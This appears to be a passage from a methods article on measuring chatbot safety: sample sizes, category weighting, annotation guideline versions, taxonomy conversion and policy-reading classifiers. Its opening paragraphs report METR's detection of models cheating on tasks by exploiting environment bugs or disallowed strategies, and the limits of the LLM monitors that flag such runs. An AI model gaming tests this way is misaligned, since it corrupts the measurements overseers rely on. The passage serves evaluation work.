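All three estimates also depend on which runs METR labelled as cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Its post on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't say how it identified the runs or how many there were. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's general procedure, in which LLMs, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, then several human reviewers check them and decide whether to change the scores.

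METR gave more detail for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An LLM monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. METR reports that counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Less than 4% of the runs changed the estimate by more than a quarter. Without the human review, METR would have labelled almost twice as many runs as cheating.

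Reviewers can correct false alarms, but they don't see unflagged cheating. The monitor had caught 95% of known cases in an earlier collection. In a smaller comparison, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) checked a cruder monitor against a search for suspiciously high scores. Both methods found the same two cases, the monitor alone found two more, and the search alone found one more.

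METR also thinks that the wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The wording affects the label too, since reviewers can hardly call a strategy disallowed if the instructions don't rule it out.

### How many responses each category needs

A single unsafe rate doesn't show which harms the chatbot handles badly. Reporting a rate for each category does, but it divides the data. For a failure rate p measured on n randomly chosen responses, the usual 95% margin of error is about

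1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a failure rate of 10%, 100 responses give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and 1,000 give about 2. A developer who wants the smaller margin for each of 14 categories needs 14,000 responses, 1,000 relevant to each.

The formula is unreliable for very small samples. If a chatbot fails on one of ten prompts in a category, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 45%. The true rate is also uncertain when no failures are observed, since a chatbot that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 prompts in a row.

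Reporting many categories also produces more false alarms. Suppose two chatbots are equally safe in all 14 categories, and the developer tests each category for a difference at the usual 5% significance level. There is about a 51% chance that at least one category will appear to differ.

Measuring what share of unsafe texts a classifier finds takes even more data when such texts are rare. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. About 27 of 1,000 random posts were unsafe. The best model found 67% of them, but with so few unsafe posts, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

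These margins cover only the luck of the sample, not consistent labelling errors.

### When the mix of categories changes the ranking

An overall failure rate is an average of the category rates, weighted by how many prompts each category has, so changing the mix of prompts can reverse a ranking of models. The category rates below come from OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that OpenAI made from its general model gpt-oss. OpenAI also tested both models as chatbots, although it does not recommend using the classifier that way. The two prompt mixes are invented.

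| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on personal data | 11.2% | 7.5% |
| Failures on threatening harassment | 16.8% | 23.3% |
| Overall, with 80% personal data prompts | 12.3% | 10.7% |
| Overall, with 20% personal data prompts | 15.7% | 20.1% |

gpt-oss-safeguard looks safer if more than about 64% of the prompts concern personal data, and gpt-oss looks safer otherwise. Neither model has to change for the ranking to reverse.

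The right weights depend on the purpose. Weighting results by real traffic shows how often users encounter a failure, while weighting harms equally stops common ones from dominating the result. A developer who compares this year's chatbot with last year's should apply the same weights to both, because otherwise a change in what users ask could look like a change in safety.

The share of unsafe texts also affects F1. The best model in Majumdar and colleagues' test had an F1 of 0.60 on random posts but 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, of which 84% were unsafe. With so few safe posts in the moderated set, the model had fewer chances to flag one by mistake.

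### Changing categories after annotation

Users of the results often ask for different categories later. If the developer merges harassment and hate, a program can compute the new label from the old ones. If annotators could choose several labels, the program needs the labels on each response, because adding the totals would count some responses twice. In the earlier example, 30 responses had both labels, so merging the 120 insults and 80 privacy violations would give 170 responses instead of 200.

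Splitting a category, by contrast, requires people to reread its responses, and widening its definition may mean rereading safe responses too.

Unsafe rates from before and after a revision also can't be compared directly. Suppose the rate was 10% last quarter under version 1 of the guidelines and is 13% this quarter under version 2. The developer can have annotators use version 2 to relabel 1,000 randomly chosen responses from last quarter. If they label 12% unsafe, about two of the three percentage points come from the new guidelines. The remaining point is within the margin of error, so there is no clear evidence that the chatbot got worse.

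For this comparison, the developer has to know which version produced each label. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of clinical trial results, is a useful example. Its annotators refined the guidelines on 132 abstracts and fixed them as "version 1" before labelling the remaining 360. Three later changes produced "version 2".

### Recording the guideline instead of the class

Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose a way to avoid some relabelling, called guideline-centred annotation. It separates two decisions that annotators usually make together:

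1. Annotators read a text and record which guidelines apply to it. They don't see the classes.
2. A fixed table, written by the researchers, converts each guideline into a class.

Suppose annotators label 40 responses "quotes a slur to explain it", and a table converts that label to the verdict "acceptable". If the developer later launches a chatbot for children and wants to forbid such quotations, it can change the verdict on all 40 responses by editing one entry in the table.

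Ruggeri and colleagues tried the method on 200 sentences from news articles. Two annotators labelled each sentence subjective or objective in the ordinary way, while two others chose from 12 guidelines. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the two batches of 100 sentences.

| | Ordinary labels | Guideline-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the class | 0.54 and 0.62 | 0.46 and 0.58 |
| Agreement on the guideline | Not recorded | 0.29 and 0.39 |
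| Time per 100 sentences | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

The second pair disagreed about the guidelines in 115 cases. In 66 of these they agreed on the class, so class labels alone would have hidden the disagreement. The annotators who used ordinary labels said they relied increasingly on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

Those hidden disagreements limit how far the labels can be reused. If a new set of classes separates two guidelines that annotators often confuse, their mistakes carry over into the new labels. The method also can't supply a distinction that isn't in any of the guidelines.

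At these speeds, labelling 10,000 responses would take 250 hours instead of 100. The extra 150 hours is enough to relabel everything one and a half times, so the method saves time only if the developer expects several major revisions. Recording guidelines just for the 1,000 unsafe responses would add 15 hours, which is easier to justify. The study had only four annotators, though, and chatbot responses are longer than news sentences.

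Annotators could instead be asked for the class and the guideline together, which looks like less work. Ruggeri and colleagues object that annotators may decide on the class first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

Recording which guideline applies to each comment can also show whether a model is right for the wrong reason. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a classifier on social media comments with 11 guidelines about sexism. It chose the wrong guideline for 423 of the 788 comments it correctly called sexist.

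### Converting one taxonomy to another

Developers also have to convert labels when they combine datasets or compare their results with others'. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least ten non-equivalent schemes in the datasets it surveyed. It calls its conversion to six common categories "a documented judgment, not a measurement".

Qwen3Guard's categories and the MLCommons list illustrate the difficulties. Going by the published names and definitions, a reasonable conversion is:

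| Qwen3Guard category | MLCommons category | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Convert automatically |
| Personally identifiable information | Privacy | Convert automatically |
| Copyright violation | Intellectual property | Convert automatically |
| Non-violent illegal acts | Non-violent crimes | Convert, then check a sample |
| Violent | Violent crimes or indiscriminate weapons | Reread |
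| Sexual content or sexual acts | Sexual content, sex-related crimes or child sexual exploitation | Reread |
| Unethical acts | Hate speech, defamation or none | Reread |
| Politically sensitive topics | Usually none | Record as having no counterpart |
| Jailbreak (prompts only) | None, since it is a style of attack | Record as having no counterpart |

The MLCommons category for specialized advice is missing from the table because no Qwen3Guard category corresponds to it. After conversion, a dataset might appear to contain no dangerous medical advice only because nobody had looked for it. The developer should report that category as "not measured" instead of zero.

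Relabeling a broad category as a narrower one distorts the counts. Qwen3Guard's "unethical acts" category includes insults and misinformation as well as hate speech. If 200 responses had that label and only 50 contained hate speech, relabeling all 200 as hate speech would make the hate speech count four times too high.

Converting in the other direction is easier for violence, because violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons both fit under "violent". But the MLCommons labels would still provide no examples of ordinary insults.

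Abdelnasser and colleagues put categories without a counterpart into "others", but kept harmful and harmless ones apart. For instance, they put material harm caused by misinformation into "others (harm)". *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* also keeps every original label, so a reader who disagrees with a conversion can redo it.

A developer may also deliberately depart from a standard list. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* reduces the 12 MLCommons hazards to seven categories. It merges hazards that have too little training data or that a classifier detects by similar features, such as violence and weapons. Its category for harmful advice is wider than the MLCommons one, so rates for the two categories are not comparable even though their names are similar.

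### Classifiers that read the policy

A guard model with fixed categories usually needs retraining when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead takes the policy as input each time it runs (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025), so a developer can revise a definition and reclassify old responses the same day.

OpenAI tested it with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels on all of them.

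| Model | Correct on every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |

The 46.3% counts only cases where the model got every policy right, so its accuracy on individual policies is higher. If there were five policies and errors were independent, it would be about 86% on each. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the actual per-policy accuracy could be higher or lower than 86%. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset, the same model had an F1 of 82.9%.

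*AdaGuard* (2026), a newer and much smaller model, had an F1 score of 88.2 on policies held out from its training, just behind a far larger general model at 88.8. These scores can't be compared with OpenAI's 46.3%, which is based on a different metric and different policies.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than its policy-reading model, especially for complex risks. Running that model on every text is also slow and takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content the model examines.

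The policy also has to be detailed. When Majumdar and colleagues added Bluesky's detailed rules to the short label descriptions they gave general-purpose models, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%. Giving the best model past decisions as examples worked about as well as giving it the policy (0.59 against 0.60) but took about three times as much time and money. Not every guard model follows a policy it is given. Llama Guard had an F1 of only 0.14 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was based on, and giving it the full policy did not close the gap.

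*LPG* (2026) directly tests whether a classifier uses the policy. For 30% of the unsafe examples, the paper deletes every rule that the text violates and changes the correct answer to "safe". A classifier that still answers "unsafe" is relying on a standard of harm other than the policy. The test needs no new annotation, but only because the dataset records which rules each text violates.

### The human labels that remain necessary

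Someone still has to check whether a policy-reading classifier's labels are correct. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two researchers labelled all 4,000 posts and a third settled their disagreements. Kappa was 0.81. Without these reference labels, the researchers could have measured how often the models agreed with one another, but not how often they were correct.

The developer could use a smaller reference set. With 100 unsafe responses in each of 14 categories, annotators would label 1,400 responses. If the classifier misses 10% of the unsafe responses in a category, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The set also needs safe responses, including borderline ones, to measure false alarms. Annotators should label all the responses without seeing the classifier's answers.

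The test set also needs examples for each important rule. When Majumdar and colleagues asked one model to justify its decisions on the moderated posts, it cited only half of the policy's 177 rules. Some of the others may not have applied, but good scores on those posts are little evidence of how the model would apply the uncited rules.

After a policy change, annotators have to relabel the reference examples that the change affects. The developer may also need human labels to improve the instructions. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) has an LLM annotate texts, compares its labels with human reference labels, revises the guidelines and repeats the cycle.

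### What to publish beside a score

A reader needs to know how the developer produced a rate before comparing it with another. Agreement for each category is more informative than overall agreement, such as the 92% in the first confusion matrix. For one category, it equals

2 × (both chose it) / (times A chose it + times B chose it)

This gives 172/180, or 0.96, for "safe", but only 12/20, or 0.60, for "unsafe". The developer could publish the following details with a score (the entries are invented):

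| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Rate and counting rule | 5% unsafe, plus 7% controversial, which count as safe |
| Sample | 1,000 responses drawn at random from March traffic; margin of 1.4 points |
| Guideline version | Version 2.1, with its full text and a list of changes since 2.0 |
| Who labelled | Two trained annotators, with a senior reviewer for disagreements |
| Agreement per category | Safe 0.96, controversial 0.48, unsafe 0.71 |
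| Merging rules | Harassment and hate merged after the second pilot |
| Category weights | Shares in March traffic |
| Conversions | Original labels kept; 12 responses had no counterpart in the MLCommons list |

If the developer also releases the individual labels, readers can apply a different counting rule or merge the categories in another way. When the responses contain private information, the developer can withhold the text and publish the labels with anonymous response and annotator IDs.
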